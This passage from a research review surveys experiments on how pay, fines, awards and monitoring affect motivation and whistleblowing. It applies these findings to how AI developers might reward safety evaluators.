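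*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) is the largest study of motivation and performance together. It combined 183 sets of results from schools, workplaces and physical activities, covering 212,468 people. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not there were incentives, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. Intrinsic motivation was the better predictor of the quality of work, and incentives were the better predictor of its quantity.

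If this holds at AI developers, money should increase the number of tests evaluators run more than the thought they put into them. However, the evidence on motivation is largely correlational. People who are good at something tend to enjoy it, so the figures don't show how much quality would fall if an employer made the work less enjoyable.

Cerasoli and his co-authors also found that motivation predicted performance less well when incentives depended directly on performance, and they compared this pattern to crowding out. But the pattern can arise without anyone losing interest. Suppose a devoted evaluator finds 10 flaws a month and an indifferent one finds 4. After the company starts paying for flaws, the devoted evaluator finds 12 and the indifferent one finds 11. Motivation now predicts little of the difference in their results, but only because the money has given the indifferent evaluator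 a reason to work.

### Publication bias and the size of the effect

Economists have generally expected pay to improve performance, so a study that finds no improvement may strike them as a failure. Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, tested whether this expectation had distorted the published record. They collected 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies in economics journals. Because the studies measured everything from exam grades to blood donations, they converted each estimate into a partial correlation:

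r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty, and df is roughly the number of observations. An r of 0 means no relationship, and an r of 1 means a perfect one. A typical just-significant result, with a t of 2 and 400 observations, gives an r of about 0.10.

The average of all the published estimates was 0.046, but imprecise studies tended to report larger gains than precise ones. If researchers reported everything they found, small and imprecise studies would scatter evenly around the same average as large ones. In one model, the expected published estimate is 0.014 + 0.879 × the standard error. With the same underlying effect of 0.014, a study with a standard error of 0.02 would then report about 0.03, and one with a standard error of 0.10 would report about 0.10.

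Another of their methods implied that insignificant results were about a third as likely to be published as significant ones. After correction, most methods put the effect at around 0.02. A researcher would need about 10,000 observations to distinguish an effect that small from zero. The corrected effect was close to zero in every setting for field experiments, and 0.07 for laboratory experiments (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14).

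Publication bias in this literature made incentives look better than they were. It may have had the opposite effect in the older psychology experiments, because the surprising and publishable finding there was that rewards do harm. Cala and his co-authors note in a VoxEU summary that none of the earlier psychology meta-analyses of performance, including those by Weibel and by Kim, had corrected for publication bias.

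A near-zero effect fits poorly with economists' standard model, but it isn't evidence of crowding out either. If payment mainly destroyed people's interest in the work, its effect should be worst on appealing tasks, but the average estimate before correction was higher for appealing tasks (0.069) than for unappealing ones (0.025). Cala and colleagues point out that classifying tasks as appealing was subjective. They also suggest that thinking about the reward may distract people, which would hurt performance on any task without changing their motives.

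In *Do Women Respond Less to Performance Pay?*, Bandiera, Fischer and colleagues reanalysed 17 experiments with 8,791 people and found that stronger performance pay raised output by 0.36 standard deviations on average. This is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.18, nine times the corrected figure from Cala and his co-authors.

Bandiera and her co-authors included only experiments in which individuals made a real effort to produce something, such as picking fruit, grading exams or inspecting electronics, and excluded team incentives. In the larger collection, 63 per cent of the estimates concern school grades or charitable acts, and only 9 per cent concern work. The experiments Bandiera's team included are probably more relevant to a company deciding how to pay for countable output. The results on charitable behaviour are closer to an act of conscience, such as questioning a release,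 and they were among the weakest even before correction, at 0.035.

### Fines, nuclear waste and blood

The experiments on puzzles concern enjoyment. To learn whether money also weakens a sense of duty, economists turned to civic behaviour.

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled. The centres abolished the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed high.

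Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on the staff until the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. Alternatively, they may have feared that their child would lose her place if they were persistently late, then learned from the fine that the worst outcome was a $3 charge. They would still have known this after the fine was removed, so this explanation works even if their feelings of guilt never changed. Either way, a small penalty did lasting damage to a norm that had worked tolerably well without one. A developer that charged teams a token sum for late incident reports would run the same risk.

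Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found an even larger effect in Switzerland in 1993, when they surveyed 305 residents of a community that the authorities were considering as a site for nuclear waste. About 51 per cent said they would accept the site. When the researchers asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament gave every resident compensation of between roughly $2,200 and $6,500 a year, support fell to about 25 per cent.

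These sums were substantial, so the result goes against the idea that only small payments do harm. But the question was hypothetical, and people are often reluctant to tell an interviewer that money changed their mind about a civic duty. Some respondents may also have taken a generous offer as a sign that the site was dangerous. IZA World of Labor uses this survey to illustrate a general pattern in which studies that find harm mostly rely on what people say they would do, while studies that find benefits observe what people do.

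That pattern has important exceptions. Parents in Haifa actually arrived late, and students in Deci's experiments stopped working on the puzzles. Research on blood donation also found evidence on both sides in people's real behaviour. That debate goes back to the social scientist Richard Titmuss, who claimed in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood would drive away altruistic donors and attract people with a reason to hide diseases.

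Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) tested the first part of this claim with 262 students in Gothenburg, Sweden. They invited the students to take a health examination to become blood donors. Some were offered no money, some were offered 50 kronor (about $7), and some could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a charity. Among women, 52 per cent agreed without payment, 30 per cent with payment, and 53 per cent when they could give the money away. Payment made no significant difference among men.

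The effect of the charity option fits the theory that payment reduces the credit people get for a good act, because the option kept the payment but let the women show that they weren't doing it for the money. But the finding depends on comparing perhaps fifty women in each group, and Titmuss's argument gave no reason to expect that men would be unaffected.

Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2012) found, in data on nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and in a field experiment, that drives offering gifts collected more blood and that more valuable gifts attracted more donors. The share of people turned away as ineligible did not rise. These results contradict both parts of Titmuss's claim. According to IZA World of Labor, donors gave no less after the rewards ended than before they began, although some had shifted their donations to coincide with a reward.

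These results can be partly reconciled. Most of the American rewards were items such as T-shirts or gift cards, which donors could see as a thank-you, and many donors were already used to them. The Swedish students got an unfamiliar offer of cash for something most of them had never done. For an AI developer, this suggests that a modest gift after a useful report may be safer than a published price per report. The two sets of studies differ in many other ways, so researchers would have to vary the form of a reward while keeping its value constant to be sure.

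### Payments for conservation and public goods

Governments and charities pay farmers, fishers and other land users in many countries to protect forests, water or wildlife. If the payments destroyed people's own reasons for conservation, the land could end up worse off once the money ran out.

*Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments in which 2,894 real resource users made 44,540 decisions in conservation games. Payments increased conservation on average, and there was no sign of crowding out after they stopped. This held whether conservation benefited the players' own community or outsiders, though payments worked better when it benefited their own community.

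This is better evidence than a performance study because, like Deci's experiment, it includes behaviour after the payment. It also involves far more people. But players in these games risk small stakes for about an hour, and the meta-analysis itself raises doubts about how well such games represent real decisions.

An average effect of zero can also hide a drop in motivation among the most committed people. Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* They gave 2,058 people in rural Senegal real money to divide between themselves and a public good. Everyone played two games in random order, one with a private benefit for donating up to a fixed threshold and one without.

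Suppose a person would give 800 francs without an incentive, and the benefit she receives for donating stops growing at 500 francs. The incentive gives her no reason to change her donation, so if she gives less than 800 when it is offered, it has probably reduced the satisfaction she gets from giving. The researchers found that people who gave more than the threshold without the incentive gave 13 per cent less with it.

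Some of this fall may be a statistical artefact, because people who happened to be unusually generous in one game would tend to give less in another, whatever the incentive. But this should happen regardless of which game came first, and the fall was larger when people gave freely first and then faced the incentive. Lancker and colleagues found no strong decline when the incentive came first, which suggests that most of its effect disappeared once it was removed.

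The fall was also larger among the most generous donors and among people with more wealth or education, though the analysis by wealth and education was not planned in advance. An AI developer could create a similar threshold by paying each evaluator for her first five flaw reports in a quarter. Evaluators who used to file two reports might file five, while those who used to file twelve might file ten. The total could rise even as the most conscientious staff reported fewer flaws.

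### The conditions that make crowding out likely

The evidence that rewards weaken motivation is strongest when people expect the reward and know that it depends on the task. Dozens of randomised experiments compare such rewards with unexpected rewards, praise or no reward, and both sides of the dispute among psychologists accept that expected rewards of this kind can reduce interest in enjoyable work. People also have to find the task worthwhile for its own sake, so paying staff to label data or check logs is unlikely to crowd out much motivation.

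Moderate evidence suggests that financial incentives weaken motivation more when people already make the effort without pay. This evidence comes mainly from the order effect in Senegal and from the parents in Haifa, who had mostly arrived on time without a fine. A developer whose evaluators already report flaws without pay therefore has more to lose by paying for reports than one whose evaluators report almost nothing.

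The evidence on how the size of a payment matters is weak. The theories discussed earlier predict that small sums do the most harm, and the fine in Haifa was small. But the large sums in the Swiss survey also reduced support, and Cala and colleagues found that larger rewards improved performance no more than smaller ones. "Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All", the title of another paper by Gneezy and Rustichini, is a plausible rule for some tasks, but nobody has established how much is enough for an evaluator.

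It is also unclear how long the damage lasts. Lateness in Haifa continued for at least several weeks after the fine ended, whereas blood donors, players in conservation games and most participants in Senegal returned to their earlier behaviour. Lasting damage seems more likely when the payment changes what a whole group considers normal than when each person decides privately.

### From students to specialists

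Only 113 (7 per cent) of the 1,568 estimates that Cala and colleagues collected come from employees. Most come from students, and the sums involved are typically tiny by AI developers' standards. A $5,000 bonus that would change the lives of many participants in Senegal would make little difference to OpenAI's head of preparedness.

A small bonus is a weak incentive for a highly paid specialist, but what it implies about her motives or her employer may matter as much to her as it would to a student. If so, small bonuses would do relatively more harm at AI developers than in the experiments. The larger effect among wealthier people in Senegal points in this direction, although "wealthier" there meant things like having grid electricity, and those people also tended to give more to begin with.

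There are also reasons to expect less harm in AI labs. In the 1999 meta-analysis, material rewards reduced children's interest more than college students', so experienced adults may be even less susceptible. People who have worked in the technology industry for years are used to bonuses and shares, and familiarity seems to have reduced the harm in blood donation. They have also been interested in AI safety for longer than participants in the experiments had been interested in their puzzles.

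Solving a puzzle for its own sake is a lot like looking for a model's weaknesses, so Deci's findings may well apply to a payment for each weakness found. The puzzle and blood donation experiments are much less informative about an evaluator who asks her managers to delay a launch, because she risks her colleagues' goodwill and her career, and the participants in those experiments did not. When an act carries such risks, even a strong sense of duty may not be enough to make someone do it, and money might matter more by compensating for the risks than by changing the person's motive.

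## Field experiments with workers who care about the mission

People who take a job partly because of its purpose are a closer comparison to safety staff than students who solve puzzles for an hour, because safety staff have also chosen their work. Economists have run several randomised experiments with such people, mainly in Africa and Latin America, where governments and charities were filling hundreds of similar new posts and could vary the pay or the job advertisement from place to place.

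### Does higher pay attract the wrong people?

In Uganda, the development charity BRAC recruits village women as part-time health promoters, who visit households, give advice and check on pregnant women. Their only income from the job is the profit on goods they sell, such as soap and salt. Earnings vary so much that BRAC could truthfully advertise the same job as well paid or badly paid. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) used this variation to test how advertised pay affects recruitment. BRAC told women in some villages the most that a promoter earned in a month (about $59), in others the average ($9), and in others the least ($2).

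J-PAL, a network of development economists, reports in its summary *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* that about three people applied per vacancy with the high earnings figure and two with the low one. Deserranno reports in her doctoral thesis, *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), that the high figure made women who had never volunteered in health care three times as likely to apply, but made women who had volunteered 36 per cent less likely to. BRAC appointed 301 promoters. When researchers later invited them to donate privately to a health charity, those recruited with the high figure gave 55 per cent less than those recruited with the low one.

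To find out why, Deserranno surveyed 6,844 people in other villages, since asking about the job where she was recruiting might have influenced who applied. Among people who saw the low figure, 40 per cent thought promoters did the job mainly to earn money rather than to improve health, compared with 47 per cent of those who saw the high figure. The advertised pay did not change how difficult they expected the work to be. As in Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 model, people took the offer as information about the job, but they drew conclusions about its purpose rather than its difficulty.

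Promoters recruited with the high figure were also 14 percentage points more likely to leave within two years. Some may have been disappointed, since they had expected up to $59 a month and most earned far less. After Deserranno adjusted for differences in social motivation, the gap shrank by 40 per cent and was no longer statistically significant, so motivation seems to explain a good part of it, but not all. The more socially motivated promoters also visited more households and carried out more pregnancy checks. BRAC has since changed its recruitment to emphasise volunteering and play down the earnings.

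In Mexico, higher pay attracted more capable applicants who were no less motivated to serve the public. In 2011, the federal government recruited development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities, offering 5,000 pesos a month at some recruitment sites and 3,750 at others. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, compared the 2,254 people who sat the recruitment exam across 106 sites. Applicants at the better-paid sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs, scored half a point higher on a 12-point reasoning test, and were more conscientious. They also scored slightly higher, by 0.09 standard deviations, on a questionnaire about their motivation for public service.

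Applicants for government jobs have an obvious reason to tell the government that they value public service, and nobody had told these applicants whether their answers would count. The results for their reported behaviour are more mixed. About 51 per cent of applicants at the better-paid sites had done charity work in the past year, against 61 per cent at the other sites. Applicants at the better-paid sites were about as likely to have volunteered, and were slightly more cooperative in a hypothetical game. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that higher pay did not harm motivation overall, and their data support this better than they support the claim that higher pay improved it.

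The third experiment varied the advertised career prospects instead of pay. In 2010 Zambia's government created a new post of community health assistant to replace informal volunteers, and officials worried that a civil service career would attract people with little connection to the villages. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) had some districts recruit with a poster urging people to "boost your career" and others with one asking whether they wanted to serve their community. Everyone hired then received the same information about promotion and trained together for a year, so any later difference in their work should reflect differences in the people each poster brought in.

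The career poster attracted applicants who were more able but, on average, less concerned about others, as the officials had feared. But the selection panels gave most weight to ability, and the ablest applicants cared just as much about others whichever poster had attracted them. The people hired through the career poster made 29 per cent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, the share of young children who were underweight was 25 per cent lower. That is a very large effect for a change of poster, but Ashraf and colleagues found improvements in three independent sets of data, which makes it more credible: the workers' own reports, clinic records and a household survey.

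The ablest applicants would be this committed because they could earn the most elsewhere. Suppose researchers value doing safety work at between 0 and 10, and take a safety job if that value plus the salary at least matches what they could earn elsewhere. If the salary is 10, the ablest person the employer can attract could earn 20 elsewhere, and she will come only if she values the mission at 10. If the salary is 15, that person could earn 25 elsewhere, and she too must value the mission at 10. The higher salary also attracts people who could earn 12 elsewhere and don't care about safety at all. Average commitment among applicants falls, but an employer that picks only the ablest gets abler people who are just as committed.

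| | Uganda | Mexico | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varied | Advertised earnings of $2, $9 or $59 a month | Salary of 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month | Poster about community or career |
| Applicants' ability | Similar education | Higher with more pay | Higher with career poster |
| Applicants' social motivation | Lower with more pay | Slightly higher in questionnaire, mixed in behaviour | Lower on average, equal among the ablest |
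| Later performance | Worse with more pay | Not part of the study | Better with career poster |

Several differences between the experiments help explain these results. BRAC's job combined selling with health care, so high earnings suggested that selling came first, whereas a government salary in Mexico did not. The villagers in Uganda also knew nothing about the job or BRAC, and Deserranno expects pay to act as a signal only when people are unfamiliar with the job. Her candidates differed little in education, so there were few exceptionally able people for higher pay to attract. Pay also varied far more in Uganda, where the highest advertised figure was almost 29 times the lowest, than in Mexico, where the higher salary was only a third above the lower one.

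Selection effects may also be small in some settings. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a slide deck on a later disease surveillance experiment in Sierra Leone, reports that changes in recruitment made little difference, while community monitoring and financial incentives mattered.

A safety job at a commercial AI developer, like the BRAC job, mixes a social purpose with a business one. If an advertisement for the job dwells on the value of the company's shares, candidates could conclude that the business purpose comes first. But most candidates will know far more about OpenAI or Anthropic than the Ugandan women knew about BRAC, so they have less need to infer the job's purpose from its pay. Ability also varies greatly among AI researchers, which makes the Zambian result more relevant.

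The reasoning from the Zambian experiment holds only if the job pays able people less than they could earn elsewhere, so that accepting it shows commitment. Some developers may not meet this condition. If a developer matches every outside offer, even the most able candidates can accept the job without caring about safety. Hiring for ability would then no longer select for commitment too, and the developer would have to assess commitment separately.

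### Money and recognition for people already in the job

The selection experiments do not show how a reward affects someone who already has the job. In Lusaka, Zambia, a public health organisation trained hairdressers and barbers to explain HIV prevention to their customers and sell female condoms. In *No margin, no mission*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014) randomly assigned 1,222 of these stylists, grouped by neighbourhood, to one of four arrangements for a year. Some received nothing for their sales, some kept 10 per cent of the price, and others kept 90 per cent. The rest received no money but were given a large paper thermometer to display in the salon, which staff stamped with a star for every pack sold.

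The stars more than doubled sales. If every stylist had received them, total sales would have been about 23,100 condoms, compared with about 12,600 at the 90 per cent margin and 10,700 with no reward. The effect lasted all year, so it was not just the novelty. To test whether the thermometers worked as advertising, the researchers gave some of the other salons an identical-looking display showing average sales in the area instead of the stylist's own. Those displays had no effect on sales.

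The payments were so small that the experiment is weak evidence that recognition works better than money. A pack of two cost about 10 cents, so a stylist on the 90 per cent margin earned 9 cents per pack. The average stylist restocked nine packs in the year, which would have earned about 80 cents at that margin. Ashraf and colleagues found signs that the payments raised sales among the poorest stylists, and they expect that large enough payments would have raised sales more than the stars did.

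The experiment also provides evidence on crowding out. During training, the researchers gave each stylist about $2.50 and let them privately donate any part of it to a hospice for people with HIV. The generous donors responded better than the others to both money and stars, the opposite of what we would expect if payment weakened a sense of mission. This is striking because several theories predict that tiny payments do the most harm. According to J-PAL's *The Role of Incentives in the Distribution of Public Goods in Zambia*, the stars were more than twice as effective among stylists who cared about the cause. However, the experiment measured sales while the rewards were in place, so it can't rule out a loss of motivation after they ended.

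The stars also seemed to work better where more of the neighbouring salons had them, probably because stylists compared themselves with one another. Such comparisons come easily in the close-knit teams at AI developers. But a star for each sale still rewards quantity. A public tally of the flaws each evaluator finds would encourage her to look for many small ones, much as a cash payment would, and so bring back the multitask problem.

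### Rewards for employees' ideas

*A Field Experiment in Motivating Employee Ideas* (Gibbs, Neckermann and Siemroth, 2017) analyses a trial at HCL Technologies, a large Indian outsourcing company, that comes closer to what an AI developer might do. HCL invited all its employees to submit ideas for better products and processes through an internal website. For the trial, it chose 19 teams, each serving one client, with more than 11,000 employees in total. It randomly selected some of the teams and rewarded their members for ideas over 13 months.

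An employee in those teams earned nothing for submitting an idea. If the client approved it, she received points worth about 2.2 per cent of a junior employee's monthly take-home pay, which she could exchange for goods. If the client later gave it the top rating, she received points worth about another 40 per cent. For comparison, 40 per cent of a month's salary for OpenAI's head of preparedness would be roughly $18,500 before tax.

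The rewards improved the quality of the ideas. The chance that a reviewed idea was good enough for HCL to show to the client rose by about 20 percentage points, and the chance that the company accepted it for implementation rose by 15 to 18 points. The number of ideas barely changed, because more employees took part but each submitted fewer. This fits the multitask theory, since the scheme rewarded quality but not quantity. Gibbs and colleagues expect that paying for each submission would have brought in more but worse ideas.

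The researchers looked for crowding out in two ways. First, they compared employees who had submitted ideas before the trial, when there was no reward, with those who hadn't. The earlier contributors had presumably been more motivated, so if the reward weakened motivation, it should have affected them more. But the effect on them was no larger. The reward changed the number of ideas they submitted by an estimated −0.02 per person over the 13 months, compared with −0.05 for everyone else. Second, the researchers followed the teams for another 13 months after the reward ended. Participation stayed higher than before the trial, and the quality of ideas returned to its original level instead of falling below it.

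The second test is more persuasive because, like Deci's, it continued after payment stopped, but it did so for over a year and with real employees. The first relies on a crude measure, since only about 8 per cent of employees counted as earlier contributors, and some of them may have submitted ideas to impress their managers.

The trial also had only 19 teams, and the rewarded and unrewarded teams differed at the start, so the results depend on statistical adjustments. HCL's comparison of simple averages suggested the reward had failed, and the company dropped it. After seeing the researchers' analysis, it introduced a similar company-wide scheme but added points for submitting ideas, which could undo some of the gain in quality.

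HCL's employees resemble safety staff in several ways. They were technical workers who already contributed ideas without payment, though their jobs didn't formally require it, and senior people who rarely knew them reviewed their ideas. An AI developer could run nearly the same scheme for suggestions such as a better test or a new way to monitor a model.

The resemblance ends when a suggestion is unwelcome, because none of these experiments rewarded people for telling an employer to delay a product or admit a mistake. HCL and its clients wanted the ideas it paid for, and the hairdressers in Lusaka and the health workers in Zambia and Uganda were doing what their organisations wanted. If a developer copied HCL's rule and paid only for safety suggestions that a product's managers approved, staff would learn to propose easy improvements and leave out objections that might stop a launch. A panel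 with no stake in the product could decide the rewards instead, though no trial has tested whether that is enough.

### When payment for enjoyable work stops

HCL's employees may not have enjoyed writing up suggestions, and psychologists expect payment to reduce interest mainly in tasks people like. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce tested this in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks*, using a task few people dislike. They recruited volunteers to taste and rate cookies, offered them only more cookies in return, and did not tell them the tasting was part of a study.

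Esteves-Sorenson gives the details in an interview with Madrian, in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*. At the start of the first session, some volunteers learned they would receive 75 cents for each cookie they rated. They rated 62 per cent more cookies than the unpaid group and worked 29 per cent faster. At the start of the second session, they learned the payments had ended. They still rated slightly more cookies than the volunteers who had never been paid, and worked faster, which is the opposite of what crowding out predicts.

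After the payments stopped, however, the volunteers' ratings seemed to become sloppier. Esteves-Sorenson thinks they may have been retaliating for the lost money, though she calls this evidence only suggestive. An evaluator who loses a bonus could similarly run as many tests as before but write less careful reports, and a developer that counted only the tests would not notice the change.

The Esteves-Sorenson and Broce result only partly contradicts Deci's experiments. Deci measured what students did in a free break, whereas the cookie tasters were still in a session they had agreed to attend and were supposed to be rating cookies. Someone can do an expected task just as quickly after losing interest in it. The result is therefore better evidence about paid work, where employees have duties, than about what people do in their own time. Raising an awkward concern is closer to Deci's situation,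 since an employee can usually keep quiet without neglecting any duty that her manager can see.

### Awards, donations and the employer's motives

Some employers prefer rewards that look less like payment. The simplest is an award with no money attached. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested such awards on new volunteer editors at Wikipedia, which was struggling to keep them. She chose the recipients at random from those who qualified, so they were no better on average to begin with than the editors who received nothing.

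Gallus reports in *Fostering Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* that new editors who received a symbolic award were more likely to remain active, and that the effect lasted for a year. They are very unlikely to have stayed to help their careers, because editors work under pseudonyms and the award brought recognition only within a community they had just joined. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2016) suggests that the award may have made newcomers identify more with that community, though they may also have enjoyed the status.

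This field experiment studied people who care about a mission and measured their behaviour long after the reward. It shows that more newcomers stayed, but not that they edited more carefully. Wikipedia's editors are also unpaid, so an award may mean more to them than to a researcher with a large salary. At an AI developer, the result is most relevant to new members of safety teams, who are still learning whether colleagues value people who raise concerns. They would learn more about this from an award for someone whose objection delayed a release than from a bonus for hitting a target.

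Cassar and Meier (2021) found that giving to charity on workers' behalf can backfire, although it seems well suited to people who care about a cause. Their field experiment, reported in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, varied whether a firm's charitable donations depended on its workers' performance, and the conditional donations did the most damage. An earlier version, Cassar and Meier (2017), describes the experiment as a collaboration with an Italian firm and reports that workers put in more effort when the firm used money to motivate them. When it used charity for that purpose, they put in less effort than when it donated without such a motive.

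Cassar and Meier attribute this to what workers infer about the firm. Workers see pay for output as an ordinary exchange, but if a charity receives money only when they work harder, they may conclude that the firm is using a good cause to get more out of them. The harm was greatest among workers who didn't care about the charity, since the donation mattered to them only as a sign of what kind of employer they had. An AI developer that wanted to donate to safety research in its employees' names would therefore do better to give a fixed sum than to link the donation to how many tests they complete.

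What an employer says about a payment can also change its effect. In *Hidden Benefits of Reward*, a field experiment in a controlled workplace, performance pay slightly reduced output when the employer explained the task in neutral terms. When the employer added a few motivating sentences, the same pay raised output significantly. The sentences had no effect without performance pay. This is some evidence against a simple rule that money and meaning conflict, but it doesn't show that every motivating message will help. Safety staff who have seen their employer overrule serious objections would probably be hard to persuade.

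### Visible control

Employers can also try to secure good work by setting minimum requirements and checking that people meet them. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), a laboratory experiment with students. A participant playing a worker had 120 points and decided how many to give up. The participant playing her employer received two points for each point she gave up. Before she decided, the employer could require a minimum contribution or leave the choice to her.

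A minimum should make selfish workers give more, since they can no longer give nothing. But many of the others gave less when the employer imposed one, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. In the version with a minimum of 10 points, workers gave an average of about 17.5 points when the employer imposed it and 23 when the employer left the choice to them. A developer that required every evaluator to report at least two flaws a month might get only two from people who would otherwise have reported five.

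The game is much simpler than a workplace. Students had no history with their employer, and the minimum served no purpose except to limit their choice. In real jobs, monitoring may also keep conscientious workers from having to make up for careless ones. IZA World of Labor describes a field experiment in rural India in which monitoring, combined with extra pay for attendance, reduced teachers' absence while the scheme ran and afterwards. This shows that the combination need not destroy motivation, but not what monitoring would have done alone.

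Everyone agrees that teachers should turn up, and attendance is easy to check. The judgement in a safety evaluation is harder to check and to specify, so a required minimum is likely to cover only its routine parts. The Indian result may be the better guide for controls that staff recognise as necessary, such as having a second person check a dangerous-capability test, but a quota for finding flaws is closer to Falk and Kosfeld's minimum.

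### Pay that tolerates early failure

Much safety research consists of trying ideas that may not work. A bonus tied to quarterly results gives researchers a reason to stay with familiar methods, because a new one will probably produce nothing at first. Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso studied this problem in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), another laboratory experiment with students.

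Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They could make small adjustments to a strategy that already worked fairly well or try something quite different, such as a new location, and risk losing money while they learned. One group received a fixed wage and another received a share of the profit in every round. A third received a share of the profit only in the last ten rounds, so early failures didn't reduce their pay and later success raised it. The third group experimented the most and was the most likely to discover a better strategy.

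In this study, rewards for immediate success discouraged exploration, while rewards for later success encouraged it, so incentives did not make people less inventive in general. Arguments about performance pay tend to treat the two kinds of reward as one. A developer that wants new methods for detecting deception in models could therefore guarantee researchers' pay for the first year or two of a project and reward a lasting contribution at the end.

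Ederer and Manso also found that the threat of early dismissal discouraged experimentation, and that a promised severance payment reduced this effect. At companies that can dismiss most of their staff at will, a researcher may worry about her job as well as her bonus. Severance would help only if she could keep it without agreeing to stay silent about what she had found.

Players in the lemonade game could eventually tell from their profits which strategy was best. But in safety work, a thorough search for dangerous behaviour may find none because there is none to find. A developer that paid only for eventual discoveries would then pay a careful evaluator no more than a careless one.

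## Experiments on paying people to report wrongdoing

Reporting wrongdoing is more like a safety researcher's hardest decisions than selling condoms or suggesting improvements to a client is. A report usually harms somebody, often a colleague or a manager, and the person who makes it may lose her job. Reporting is difficult to study because researchers can't count the wrongdoing that nobody reports. Most therefore describe an imaginary case and ask people what they would do, or set up a game in which one participant can cheat and another can pay to expose the cheating.

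Offering money made people less likely to report wrongdoing in some experiments, but doubled or tripled reporting in others.

### People who would report anyway

*The incentives matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) surveyed a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. Each participant imagined discovering that her employer was committing fraud. Depending on the version of the story, the law protected people who reported, required them to report, fined them for staying silent, or paid them a low or a high reward. Feldman and Lobel concluded that a reward would reduce reporting in some cases.

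Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, summarise the pattern behind this conclusion. People with strong internal motivation to report were about equally willing to do so under every law. People with weak internal motivation were most willing when the law offered a high reward or threatened a fine. The differences between the laws were fairly small. Participants also thought they were more likely to report than other people were, so some probably overestimated how likely they were to report.

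If safety staff resemble the highly motivated group, a reward will persuade few of them to report problems they would otherwise keep quiet about. It could have more effect on engineers elsewhere in the company, who may see the same problems but feel less responsible for them.

### Frauds too small to earn a reward

Reward programmes often exclude small cases. Berger, Perreault and Wainberg tested how people respond when a programme exists but won't pay for the fraud they have found. Their sample was 166 graduate accounting students, according to ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018). The students read about a fraud committed by a superior and judged how likely an employee was to report it to a hotline. They thought a prompt report was less likely when the fraud was too small to qualify for a reward than when there was no reward programme.

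Suppose a programme pays only for reports of frauds above $1 million, and an accountant discovers one of $600,000. Without the programme, she might have reported it because it was wrong. Wainberg argues that the programme instead leads her to weigh what she would gain and lose by reporting, and she stays silent because she would gain nothing. This is crowding out in the strict sense, because the programme displaces her moral reason for reporting.

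But the result has other possible explanations. The university's account of the study (Hellegaard, 2017) reports that participants also thought the employee was more likely to wait for the fraud to grow. An accountant who waits until the $600,000 fraud reaches the $1 million minimum is responding to the reward, and her conscience may be no weaker than before. She may also take the minimum as a sign that the authorities don't care about smaller frauds. Because the students were predicting someone else's behaviour, their answers can't show which explanation is right. The experiment is better evidence that minimum thresholds are risky than that money weakens people's motives.

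A developer that paid staff only for reporting "critical" safety problems would create a similar threshold. It might then hear less about minor problems, which are often early signs of serious ones.

### Being paid to report a colleague

The best evidence that a reward can reduce reporting comes from schools in Afghanistan, where teachers were often absent without good reason. In 2018, surveyors for *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin, 2021) telephoned 2,040 employees at 151 schools, read each of them ten colleagues' names, and asked whether those colleagues had been at work every day in the previous week.

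Fiorin randomly varied two things. Some employees were offered about $1.30 in phone credit, or roughly two hours' pay, for each colleague they reported absent. Some heard that the education ministry might receive the names and penalise the absentees, while others received a guarantee that it would not. (In fact the ministry never received any names, and the surveyors told everyone so at the end of the call.)

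When colleagues might be punished, offering a reward lowered the share of employees who reported an absence from 15 to 10 per cent. When there was no risk of punishment, it raised the share from 6 to 12 per cent. The reward was the same amount in both cases, so it can't have failed in the first simply because it was too small to interest anyone.

Without a reward, employees reported more when their reports might have consequences, so they did want something done about absence. But many objected to making money from a colleague's punishment. In a later survey at the schools, 58 per cent supported unpaid reporting, while 69 per cent had reservations about paid reporting. The reward reduced reporting only in schools where most employees opposed paying for reports, so group norms mattered as well as individual motives.

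Fiorin thinks the employees disliked being paid for harming their peers, although he can't rule out that the money weakened their sense of civic duty. If he is right, they cared about absence as much as before, and a scheme that let them decline the money or give it away might avoid the problem. The option to give the money to charity avoided it among the Swedish women asked to become blood donors.

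This experiment is more realistic than most because the employees named real colleagues and believed their reports could matter. They also worked in close-knit groups and had reason to care about their pupils, which makes them fairly similar to a safety team. The reward didn't make their accusations less accurate. But $1.30 is very little, and a large enough reward might have outweighed their reluctance.

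Fear of retaliation may have discouraged reporting more than the reward did. Three-quarters of the employees thought they might face problems for reporting an absence, even though the surveyors had promised confidentiality. These employees were about 8 percentage points less likely to report than the others, while the reward reduced reporting by 5 points. The comparison is imperfect because people who fear retaliation may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

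### Games in which rewards increased reporting

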